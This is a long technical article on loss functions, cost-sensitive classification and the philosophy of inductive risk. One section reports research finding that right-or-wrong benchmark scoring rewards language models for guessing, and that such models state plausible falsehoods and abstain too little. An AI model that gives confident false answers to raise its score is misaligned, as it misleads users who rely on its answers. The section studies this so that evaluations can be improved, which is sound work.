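Absolute error and α-MAE are both constant-sum losses and have the same guarantee, but their accuracies on CIFAR-100 without added label errors differ by 57 points. The guarantee applies to the rule with the lowest risk, and training with absolute error did not get close to that rule. When 40% of CIFAR-100 labels were swapped for similar classes, cross-entropy was more accurate than α-MAE, by 45.5% to 42.0%. With a different schedule for reducing the step size, α-MAE was more accurate, by 65.0% to 49.1%. On CIFAR-100 labels with real human errors, α-MAE reached 59.4%, three points above the best of three earlier robust losses.

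A loss can have this kind of tolerance without a constant sum. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes a broader class, confusingly called asymmetric losses, that includes the constant-sum losses and tolerates noise when correct labels dominate.

### Symmetry as an axiom for degrees of belief

Philosophers and economists have argued about whether a good measure of error must be symmetric when the prediction is a probability. The Brier score is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for what happened and 0 for what did not. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, showed that it is the only score with a certain set of four properties, up to a positive linear transformation.

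One of Selten's four conditions is a form of symmetry. For any two probability forecasts p and q, replacing p by q when p is correct must raise the expected loss by the same amount as replacing q by p when q is correct. *The only symmetric inaccuracy measure is the Brier score* (2020) adapts the proof to measures of how inaccurate a person's beliefs are. For a single yes-or-no event, the result follows from Savage's theorem, because the increase in expected loss is a Bregman loss between the two probabilities.

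Logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, violates this symmetry condition. Forecasting 99% for an event whose true probability is 50% raises the expected loss by 1.61, while forecasting 50% when the true probability is 99% raises it by only 0.64. Under the Brier score, both increases are 0.48. If two scientific theories give these forecasts, a symmetric measure doesn't favour either before the evidence comes in. But someone who relies on the 99% forecast may take far greater risks than someone who relies on the 50% forecast, and a measure could reasonably reflect that.

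The philosopher James Joyce used a different symmetry axiom in 1998. He wanted to show that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, because any that don't are less accurate than some alternative however the world turns out. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it will not. Whether or not it rains, their Brier score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while someone with 0.5 for both scores 0.50. Under Joyce's axiom, if two sets of beliefs are equally inaccurate, a mixture of 30% of the first and 70% of the second must be as inaccurate as one with the proportions reversed, and likewise for any other proportions.

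Patrick Maher replied in 2002 that Joyce had not justified his symmetry axiom or a related one about convexity, that neither was plausible, and that the argument failed without them. Absolute error shows that the choice of measure matters. Under it, believing rain and no rain to degree 0.6 each scores 1.0 whether or not it rains, and so does believing them to degree 0.5 each. For any pair of beliefs, the score if it rains and the score if it doesn't add up to 2, so no pair can beat another in both cases. Absolute error satisfies the symmetry axiom but not the convexity axiom, which requires that averaging two different, equally inaccurate sets of beliefs reduce the inaccuracy.

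Some defenders of the argument later adopted the stronger condition, which leaves only the Brier score, to answer an objection by Aaron Bronfman. He objected that if several measures are legitimate, an alternative that is certain to be more accurate under one may not be under another, so a person might have no alternative that is certain to be more accurate under all of them. This problem doesn't arise with a single measure. Joyce rejected the stronger condition and thought the argument did not need it.

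Other philosophers start from strict propriety, which requires that a person expect their own probabilities to be the most accurate. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used it in a related 2006 argument about how to revise beliefs. Strict propriety admits both the Brier score and logarithmic loss but excludes absolute error, which favours reporting 0 or 1 over the true probability. Strict propriety is the more natural requirement because it follows from the purpose of reporting a probability, whereas symmetry needs a separate argument that errors in both directions are equally bad.

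### Requirements and conveniences

A loss used for learning need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality, because a loss can lose both properties through changes that don't affect which prediction is best. For a prediction z and an outcome y, subtracting y² from the squared error (z − y)² leaves the best prediction unchanged. The result, z² − 2zy, is −3 for a prediction of 1 and an outcome of 2, but 0 when the two are swapped. Non-negativity is also only a convention. The loss does need to be consistent for the quantity being estimated, and if it is meant to measure the actual consequences of errors, it has to reflect them.

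Symmetry and the triangle inequality are worth having when a particular guarantee depends on them. Someone estimating a median gets both automatically, since every strictly consistent loss of the standard form is a metric. Someone estimating a mean can choose squared error for its symmetry and work with its square root when a proof needs the triangle inequality. But if a missed illness is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a symmetric loss would make the proofs easier but solve the wrong problem, because it treats the two errors as equally bad.

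## What changes when false positives and false negatives have different costs?

Zero-one loss counts every mistake equally, which puts its threshold at a probability of one half. If a missed illness costs more than a false alarm, the best prediction still depends on the probability of illness, but the threshold moves to a value set by the ratio of the two costs. In regression, unequal costs move the target from the median to another quantile, which the cost ratio determines in the same way.

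### The cost table and the threshold

Write c_FP for the cost of a false positive and c_FN for the cost of a false negative, and let correct predictions be free.

| | Actually negative | Actually positive |
|---|---|---|
| Predict negative | 0 | c_FN |
| Predict positive | c_FP | 0 |

Let p be the probability that a case with a given input is positive. Predicting positive has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_FP, and predicting negative has an expected cost of p·c_FN. Predicting positive is at least as good when (1 − p)·c_FP ≤ p·c_FN, which rearranges to

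p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% risk of an illness, and a miss costs 20 while a false alarm costs 1. About 100 of them are ill. Under zero-one loss, the best rule labels everyone negative because 10% is below the threshold of one half, and the 100 misses cost 2,000. Including the costs lowers the threshold to 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the best rule labels everyone positive, and the 900 false alarms cost 900. This change raises the error rate from 10% to 90% but cuts the total cost by more than half.

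It can be best to act as if one class were true even when another is more probable. For example, it can make sense to label someone ill who is probably healthy, because the label stands for an action, such as ordering a further test. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes this the central idea of the subject.

### Which cost tables make sense

Correct predictions can have costs too, since treating a patient who really is ill still costs money. If c_TN and c_TP are the costs of a correct negative and a correct positive, the threshold becomes

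(c_FP − c_TN) / (c_FP − c_TN + c_FN − c_TP).

Each difference is the extra cost of misclassifying a case from one class. Elkan requires both differences to be positive. If only one is negative, the same prediction is best for every input.

The four numbers in the table determine a single threshold. Multiplying them all by the same positive constant doesn't change the threshold. Adding the same amount to both entries in one column doesn't change it either, because the added loss depends only on the outcome and so doesn't affect which prediction is best.

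Elkan's main warning is that people may measure the costs in a single table from different baselines. A well-known dataset on German bank customers comes with a table that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two cases. The 1 is a profit the bank never made. But the bank has the same amount of money after refusing either kind of applicant, so both refusals should have the same cost.

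The inconsistency appears when we compare two banks. A bank with one customer of each of the four types gains 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. A bank with four customers who all borrow and repay gains 4. Their results differ by 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. A consistent table charges 0 for any refusal, 5 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan. Under both tables, the bank should refuse a loan when the probability of default is at least 1/6, because the tables differ only by a constant in one column. The error therefore doesn't change lending decisions, but it distorts comparisons of total cost between groups of customers.

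Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. Approving a payment of x dollars loses x if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it is not. Comparing the expected values shows that the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is at least

(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

For a $50 payment the threshold is 23%, and for a $1,000 payment it is under 4%. No single threshold would suit both.

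### Weighting the examples or moving the threshold

There are two ways to get a cost-sensitive classifier. One is to estimate p as usual and compare it with the threshold above. The other is to put the costs into training, by giving each positive example a weight w and keeping the usual threshold of one half. With a weight, the expected loss of a prediction z at one input is proportional to

w·p·L(z, +1) + (1 − p)·L(z, −1).

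By Gneiting's rule for weighted losses, this has the same minimum as the unweighted loss in a population where the probability of a positive is

p_w = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

This exceeds one half exactly when p exceeds 1/(1 + w). Setting w = c_FN/c_FP recovers the earlier threshold, c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN), so the two methods make the same decisions. In the example above, a weight of 20 raises a 10% risk to 69%.

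Elkan proved a version that covers learners with any built-in threshold p₀. To make the learner act on a threshold p* instead, multiply the number of negative examples by

p*/(1 − p*) · (1 − p₀)/p₀.

For p* = 1/21 and p₀ = 1/2, the factor is 1/20. If the software doesn't accept weights, one can delete 19 of every 20 negatives or make 20 copies of each positive. Deleting examples wastes data, and copying them slows training. For the German bank data, the *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine learning package, uses the equivalent formula to get a weight of 5 for defaulters. It adds that the theoretical weight may not suit every learning algorithm and shows how to tune the weight on data.

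The equivalence assumes that the learner finds the best prediction at every input. Real learners don't, and then the choice of method matters.

Some learners don't produce a probability. A support vector machine trained with hinge loss estimates only which class is more probable, so its score doesn't show whether p is above 1/21. The loss has to be weighted by the costs before training, and if the costs change, the model has to be retrained.

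Other classifiers, such as naive Bayes, produce poor probabilities. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, and its estimates are usually too close to 0 or 1, though it tends to rank cases correctly. Elkan recommends choosing its cutoff by trying several on data. Reweighting would not help, because naive Bayes learns each class separately, and the weights change only its estimate of how common each class is.

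Decision trees split the data repeatedly and predict from the examples in each final group. Standard software simplifies a tree after growing it, and when one class is rare, this often leaves a single group that predicts the common class for every example. Elkan suggests skipping the simplification and smoothing the probability estimates, so that a group with k positives among n examples gets the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). A group without positives then needs at least 20 negatives for its estimate to fall below a threshold of 1/21. For both kinds of learner, Elkan advises training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

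More recent evidence from neural networks supports the same conclusion. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, giving pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other class. They also trained networks without weights and then applied the formula for p_w, and scored both methods by the weighted loss. Over five runs, the average loss was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with the later adjustment. Adjusting afterwards also gave a lower average loss for three other lung and heart conditions and for two image classes outside medicine. Unweighted training without any adjustment did worse than weighted training, so the costs did have to be included at some stage.

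Autor and colleagues explain the result by how the weights reduce the benefit of learning to tell patients apart. With a weight of 99, the best prediction is 0.917 for a patient with a 10% risk and 0.990 for a patient with a 50% risk. These predictions are so close that distinguishing the two patients lowers the loss very little, and the same holds over most of the range of risks. Classifications improved less than the loss did. Their measure of weighted correct decisions rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and did not change for two of the other conditions. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, which found that including the costs in the decision matters more than the stage at which they are included.

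### Unequal costs and unequal class sizes

Practitioners also reweight when one class is rare, using the same formula for a different purpose, often to make the two classes count equally. If 10% of cases are positive, balancing gives each positive a weight of 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 10%. If 1% are positive, the weight is 99 and the threshold 1%. But if a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the right threshold is 4.8% in both populations, so balancing would flag too few cases in the first and too many in the second. According to *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), the two kinds of weight agree when c_FN/(c_FN + c_FP) roughly equals the share of negatives.

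Predicted probabilities need correcting when the class proportions differ between training and use, but not merely because one class is rare, since p already reflects how common each class is. Elkan derives the correction from Bayes' rule, assuming that the inputs within each class look the same in both settings. Suppose half the training cases were positive, but only 10% of future cases will be. The odds of a positive are then 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 9 in use, so the correction divides all predicted odds by 9. A prediction of 0.8, or odds of 4, becomes odds of 4/9 and a probability of 0.31. The costs enter only afterward, through the threshold to which 0.31 is compared.

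### When costs change which model is best

To compare finished models, one can add up the costs of their errors. Medical researchers often use an equivalent measure called net benefit. For n patients and a threshold t, it is

(true positives)/n − (false positives)/n · t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) equals c_FP/c_FN, which *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* explains as the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. Net benefit is the share of patients who are ill minus the average cost per patient, with the cost of one false negative as the unit, so the model with the lowest total cost has the highest net benefit.

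Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared three models that screen for past misuse of prescription opioids. The data came from a US national survey for 2015 to 2019, in which 11.7% of respondents reported misuse. They used 70% of the data for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. Two of the models were tree ensembles of the same kind, trained with a cost of 3 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. One kept the standard cutoff of 0.5, and the other used a cutoff chosen on the tuning data. The third model, RUSBoost, was trained on samples with equal numbers of each class.

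The ensemble with the standard cutoff was more accurate than the tuned ensemble and RUSBoost, at 86.7%, but it missed 61.5% of the people who had misused opioids. Flagging nobody would have been right for about 88% of people. At a threshold of 0.10, where one missed case counts as much as nine false alarms, the standard ensemble had the lowest net benefit, 0.0381, compared with 0.0461 and 0.0480 for the other two. The gap between 0.0381 and 0.0480 is equivalent to detecting about ten more cases per 1,000 people with no extra false alarms. The model with the highest net benefit changed at thresholds from 0.20 to 0.30, and Washton and Toma describe the tuned ensemble and RUSBoost as statistically comparable. The data therefore give stronger grounds for rejecting the most accurate model than for choosing between the other two.

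Washton and Toma tuned the cutoff with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity (the share of ill people whom the model flags) and precision (the share of flagged people who are ill). F1 doesn't take costs as an input and can favor the worse option. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) presents a hypothetical scenario in which 20% of patients have a cancer and doctors accept up to ten biopsies to find one case, a risk threshold of 10%. The table shows the paper's four hypothetical tests. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom a test clears.

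| Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | **84%** | **60%** | 0.111 |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 51% | 0.144 |
| 95% | 50% | 59% | 48% | 0.146 |
| 99% | 47% | 57% | 48% | **0.151** |

The test with the best accuracy and F1 has the lowest net benefit, 0.111, the same as biopsying every patient.

A similar shift appeared when researchers counted costs in money and health. *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* simulated 30 years of screening for diabetic eye disease among 251,535 people in China, with 1,100 combinations of sensitivity and specificity for one model. The most accurate setting had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 87.7%. The most cost-effective setting had a sensitivity of 96.3% and a specificity of 80.4%, so it caught more disease but raised more false alarms. *Health Economic Considerations for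 the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review of the field, found no other study that had modelled this trade-off explicitly.

### The same formula in regression

When the outcome is a number, the two kinds of error are predicting too low and predicting too high. Let each unit of error cost c_low in the first case and c_high in the second. The result is the pinball loss:

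L(z, y) = c_low·(y − z) if y ≥ z, and c_high·(z − y) if y < z.

With equal costs this is a multiple of absolute error, and the proof for the median needs only one change. Raising the prediction slightly costs c_high per unit when the outcome lies at or below z, and saves c_low per unit when it lies above. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

c_high·P(Y ≤ z) − c_low·P(Y > z).

For a continuous outcome Y, the expected cost is lowest at the prediction z where P(Y ≤ z) = c_low/(c_low + c_high). Here c_low and c_high are the costs per unit of error of predicting too low and too high. If predicting too low costs four times as much as predicting too high, the best prediction is the 0.8 quantile, the value that the outcome is at or below with probability 0.8.

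A baker deciding how many loaves to make faces this problem. A loaf costs 1 to bake and sells for 5, and unsold loaves are worthless. Baking one loaf too few forgoes a profit of 4, and baking one too many loses 1. Another loaf is worth baking if its chance of selling is at least 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. This is the threshold from the cost table, with an unsold loaf as the false positive and a missed sale as the false negative. That chance falls below 0.2 once the number of loaves reaches the 0.8 quantile of demand, so the baker should stop there.

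For the five outcomes 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10, costs of 4 and 1 give these totals:

| Prediction | 1 (median) | 3 (mean) | 4 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total pinball loss | 50 | 40 | **35** | **35** | 40 |

Any prediction from 4 to 10 is optimal. Within that range, raising the prediction by 1 adds 1 to the total loss for each of the four outcomes at or below it and subtracts 4 for the outcome of 10, so the total stays the same.

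Applying the same unequal weights to squared error gives a different target, called an expectile. It is a weighted mean in which each outcome above the expectile counts four times. For the five numbers, the 0.8 expectile is (0 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 4·10)/8 = 5.625, which is the only optimal prediction. Like the mean, it depends on how far away the outcomes are. If the 10 became 1,000, the expectile would rise to about 501, while 4 would still be an optimal prediction under pinball loss. Pinball loss suits costs that grow in proportion to the error, as the baker's do, while the expectile is the right target for costs that grow with the square of the error.

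### Capping one error rate

People who can't agree on how much weight to give a missed tumour may still agree that a test should miss no more than 5% of tumours. Neyman–Pearson classification sets such a limit on the error rate in one class and makes the error rate in the other as small as possible. The limit can apply to either class, but here it will apply to false positives.

If the distribution is known, the best rule still predicts positive above a threshold, but the cap now determines that threshold. An example in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) shows how this differs from minimising the error rate. Its numbers match normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 for negatives, a mean of 2 for positives, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Capping the false positive rate at 5% puts the cutoff at 1.65, however common each class is. If positives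 are twice as common as negatives, the rule that minimises the overall error rate has a cutoff of 0.65 and wrongly flags 25.7% of negatives. However, the capped rule misses 36% of positives, compared with 9% for the other rule.

A cap on the false positive rate also implies a ratio of costs. When the classes are equally common, a case at the cutoff of 1.65 is 3.7 times as likely to be positive as negative, so the capped rule acts as if a false positive cost 3.7 times as much as a miss. When positives are twice as common as negatives, the implied ratio doubles to 7.3. A fixed cap keeps the false positive rate constant while the implied ratio varies with the population, whereas fixing the costs lets the false positive rate vary.

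Suppose the cap is 10% and we choose the cutoff at which 10% of the negatives in the sample are false positives. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows in a simulation that this fails to keep the true rate below the cap. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that tuning the costs until the sample rate looks right has the same weakness.

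The 2016 paper's remedy, the umbrella algorithm, works with any classifier that gives scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, set out the calculation:

1. Hold back n negative cases from training and sort them by score.
2. For each k, calculate the probability that a cutoff at the k-th lowest score would have a true false-positive rate above the cap α. This probability is at most v(k) = Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed from j = k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n.
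3. Use the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than a chosen tolerance δ.

With 100 held-back negative cases and both α and δ at 10%, the algorithm sets the cutoff at the 95th score, which leaves five false positives in the sample. The 90th score would leave ten, exactly 10% of the sample, but it has a 58% chance of breaking the cap. The algorithm needs at least 22 negative cases at these settings, because with fewer, even the highest score has more than a 10% chance of breaking the cap. If some of the cases labeled negative are really positive, their high scores push the cutoff up, and *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) reports earlier work showing that the algorithm then becomes too conservative.

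### Allowing the classifier to abstain

A classifier can also abstain and pass the case to a person or a better test. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct one and d for an abstention. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when p is at least 1 − d. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this kind of rule to Chow in 1970.

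With unequal costs, the option to abstain creates two thresholds. Suppose a doctor can settle any case correctly at a cost of 0.5. Predicting positive has an expected cost of 1 − p, which is below 0.5 only if p is above 50%. Predicting negative has an expected cost of 20p, which is below 0.5 only if p is below 2.5%. Between those thresholds, referring the person to the doctor has the lowest expected cost. For the 1,000 people at 10% risk, referral costs 500, compared with 900 for labelling them all positive. Abstaining saves the most at the earlier threshold of 1/21, because the better prediction costs about 0.95 there and less at any other probability.

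### Tests that grade language models right or wrong

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better however small p is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods, since developers select and tune models by such scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers strictly right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

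Their proposal is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the confidence threshold t in the question. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle value, which would actually put the threshold at two thirds.) Giving t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer produces the same incentives.

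Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect of scoring on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. They tried a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. When the question did not mention the scoring, this method lowered the accuracy of all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. But when the same answers were scored with a penalty of 1 for each error, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer would therefore have rejected the method based on accuracy but adopted it based on the penalised score.

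When the question stated the scoring rule, the models abstained more at higher thresholds, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that classifying replies only as correct, wrong or abstaining ignores how serious an error is.

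Moon later tested whether models follow the stated threshold, using 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability that a proposed answer was correct. According to Moon, *I-CALM* (2026) found a related result: answering depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors.

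Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, to a corrected estimate of the probability that its answer was right, so raising the threshold never makes the model answer more questions. At a threshold of 0.5, this method scored better than the "I abstain" line when the correction was learned on the test questions themselves. But it scored worse at 0.75 when the correction was learned on one set of questions and applied to another, so the method depends on accurate probability estimates.

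Training may work better than instructions alone. Moon trained one model on two thresholds, but it did not follow new ones consistently. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) attributes earlier failures to a lost training signal and the unstable scale of the rewards. Scale is a problem with the penalty t/(1 − t), which rises from 1 at a threshold of 0.5 to 99 at 0.99. In the same paper, models of several sizes trained with more stable rewards learned to follow stated targets without an external threshold.

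## Can the estimate be kept separate from the choice of costs?

A hospital can build the cost of a missed illness into a classifier's training, or it can train a model to estimate each patient's probability of illness and let users apply the costs afterwards. The second approach is useful when users have different costs, because a screening clinic and a surgeon can use the same probability but act at different thresholds.

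Keeping the estimate separate from the choice of costs works perfectly if the probabilities are right. But real estimates contain errors, and the training loss, labels and model design all influence which users those errors hurt. Philosophers of science began a similar argument in the late 1940s about whether scientists can report the evidence and leave others to weigh the consequences.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

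Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the estimate cannot be kept separate from the choice of costs. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin needs more support than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner thought the same was true of every statistical test, since choosing a significance level means choosing how much risk of error to take.

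Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves values and concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. In his example, a physician wants to vaccinate a child against polio and a veterinarian a monkey, and both depend on the hypothesis that a lot of vaccine contains no active virus.

Suppose the lot has a 1% chance of being contaminated. If the physician considers using a bad lot 1,000 times as harmful as discarding a good one, the chance must be below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, for the child to get the vaccine. If the veterinarian's ratio is 20, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The physician should therefore discard the lot, and the veterinarian should use it. Both can use the 1% estimate, but any single verdict would be wrong for one of them, and adopting the strictest standard would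 make it wrong for the veterinarian.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that determining that a probability is p is "nothing more than the acceptance by the scientist of the hypothesis" that it is p, so this step also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that the view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that Maxwell's equations appear in textbooks as laws, with no probability attached.

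An idealised reasoner can avoid Rudner's second step. If a probability follows by calculation from prior beliefs and data, nobody has to judge whether the evidence for that number is strong enough. Dressel's *Inductive risk* uses such a Bayesian setting to argue that a perfect scientist need not make these value judgments. A trained model also calculates its probabilities, but the people who release it must decide whether those probabilities are accurate enough to use, and that decision depends on how harmful errors would be.

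### Accepting a hypothesis without acting on it

Isaac Levi defended a third position, that scientists do accept hypotheses but need not weigh practical harms when they do. According to Audi's *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (1982), Levi argued in his first reply to Rudner, published in 1960, that a person can accept a hypothesis with no practical objective in mind, so accepting it differs from choosing to act on it. Audi adds that a scientist may accept that a drug is not toxic and still oppose its general use until it is tested further. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), Levi argued that statistical theory is compatible with this view.

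Levi did allow some mistakes to count as worse than others. According to Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, he held that the balance between kinds of error can express cognitive values, such as wanting an informative answer, which differ from ethical or economic ones. Levi later turned this into a rule that uses a "boldness" b between 0 and 1. With k possible answers, the rule rejects every answer whose probability is below b/k and accepts that the truth is among the rest. Suppose four possible causes of a fault have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. A boldness of 0.3 rejects only the last, while 0.5 rejects the last two. Choosing b means weighing the value of a more specific answer against the risk of a false one, without considering who would be harmed.

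This fits a researcher who wants to know which species a fossil belongs to. It is less helpful when a classifier's label automatically triggers an action, such as blocking a bank payment, because nobody can then accept the label without acting on it.

### Costs hidden in the labels

Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that the risk of error matters long before anyone reports a probability. Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists examined slides of rat livers for tumours. Robert Squire re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a team of seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote.

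Calling borderline tissue healthy risks weak regulation and harm to the public, while calling it cancerous risks needless costs for industry. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally spread such errors evenly across the groups, but it could not do so here because livers from the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, and most of the borderline cases came from those doses.

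The slide readings correspond to training labels in supervised learning. Suppose 8% of tissue samples clearly contain a tumour and another 6% are borderline. A model trained on these labels learns an average rate of 8% if the pathologists classify the borderline samples as negative, or 14% if they classify them as positive. A user who acts when the predicted probability is above 10% could then act on one model's prediction but not the other's for the same sample, even though both models are perfectly calibrated to their labels.

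A defender of Jeffrey could ask the pathologists for probabilities too, or keep their individual votes. If four of seven see a tumour, the label becomes 4/7, and a model trained with squared error estimates the average share of votes for a tumour. This preserves the disagreement that a majority verdict discards. But each vote still involves judgment, and somebody still has to define what counts as a tumour.

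Douglas also thought that Jeffrey's division of labour overlooked the authority of scientists. The public often treats their statements as settled and never sees the choices behind them, so it cannot weigh the risks in those choices itself.

### The dispute over machine learning

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, applies the argument to two-class classifiers. Available data are compatible with many models, and training selects one by minimising a loss. Karaca concludes that developers must make social value judgments to set the costs of the two kinds of error. This is true of a classifier trained on a cost table, but not of every classifier. Developers can instead estimate probabilities first and apply the costs later. In chest X-ray experiments by Autor and colleagues, this gave a lower loss than training with the costs.

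Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues more broadly that values influence design choices inside the learning process as well as the data and the final decisions. In one of her examples, a program recognises human shapes. People would tolerate more errors if it switched on an office light than if it steered a car. If the program reported probabilities, it could use a different threshold in each case, but its developers would still have to decide whether it was accurate enough for the car.

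In *Values in Machine Learning*, a preprint from December 2025, Sterkenburg finds some of the arguments from underdetermination too hasty, because developers' reasons for choosing an algorithm often concern only how well it learns. Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that acting on those reasons inevitably requires other value judgments.

Researchers also accept hypotheses when they interpret test scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes, in which the scores were low. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could lead to less effective policies, while the opposite mistake could raise false hopes for algorithms and waste public money. Even if researchers reported probabilities for individuals, they would still have to decide how strong a conclusion to draw from the contest.

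### Losses that reward the true probability

Jeffrey's proposal has a formal counterpart in proper losses. Let the outcome be 1 with probability p and let q be the reported probability. The expected loss of the report is

p·L(q, 1) + (1 − p)·L(q, 0).

A loss is proper if reporting the true probability, q = p, minimises the expected loss for every p, and strictly proper if no other report q does equally well. Log loss and the Brier score, which is (q − y)² for a single 0/1 outcome y, are strictly proper.

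For the Brier score, reporting q instead of p raises the expected loss by (q − p)², by the earlier proof for the mean. For log loss, the derivative of the expected loss is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is zero only at q = p. Neither loss contains an explicit cost for a false positive or a false negative, so training with either one seems to let us estimate first and choose the costs later.

A single probability completely describes the distribution of a 0/1 outcome, but when the outcome is a number, the mean alone is not enough. For example, a baker cannot work out the 0.8 quantile of demand from an estimated mean. To serve users with different losses, the model would have to estimate the whole conditional distribution.

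### Every proper loss averages over cost tables

Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that proper losses do contain costs, spread over many thresholds. Take a cost table in which a false positive costs t and a false negative costs 1 − t. Its threshold is t, so a user with this table predicts positive when q is at least t. Call the resulting cost C_t(q, y). Under mild conditions, and if a perfect report has zero loss, every proper loss can be written as

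L(q, y) = ∫ w(t)·C_t(q, y) dt,

with t running from 0 to 1 and weights w(t) that are never negative.

For smooth losses, the result follows from the formula derived earlier for losses that estimate the mean. The slope of such a loss as the report changes is w(q)(q − y), with w in place of the earlier h. If the outcome is 0, the slope is w(q)·q. Adding up these slopes from 0 to q gives

L(q, 0) = ∫ w(t)·t dt, for t from 0 to q.

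This is the total cost of false positives made by users with thresholds below q. If the outcome is 1, the same calculation from q to 1 gives the cost of misses made by users with thresholds above q.

For the Brier score, w(t) is 2 at every threshold. For log loss it is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of one half and about 22 at 1/21. Log loss therefore gives much more weight to users who act on very small or very large probabilities. Zero-one loss, applied to the class that q makes more probable, puts all the weight on a threshold of one half.

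The formula also shows the loss caused by an error in a probability. If the true probability is p and the reported one is q, the error changes the decision only for users whose threshold t lies between p and q, and each of them loses |p − t|.

Suppose half of all patients have a 2% risk of an illness and the other half have a 50% risk. Model A reports these risks as 7% and 50%, and model B reports them as 2% and 60%. The table shows how much each model's loss or cost exceeds that of the true probabilities.

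| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess Brier score | **0.001** | 0.005 |
| Excess log loss | 0.013 | **0.010** |
| Extra cost per 1,000 patients: miss 20, false alarm 1 | 290 | **0** |
| Extra cost per 1,000 patients: miss 9, false alarm 11 | **0** | 500 |

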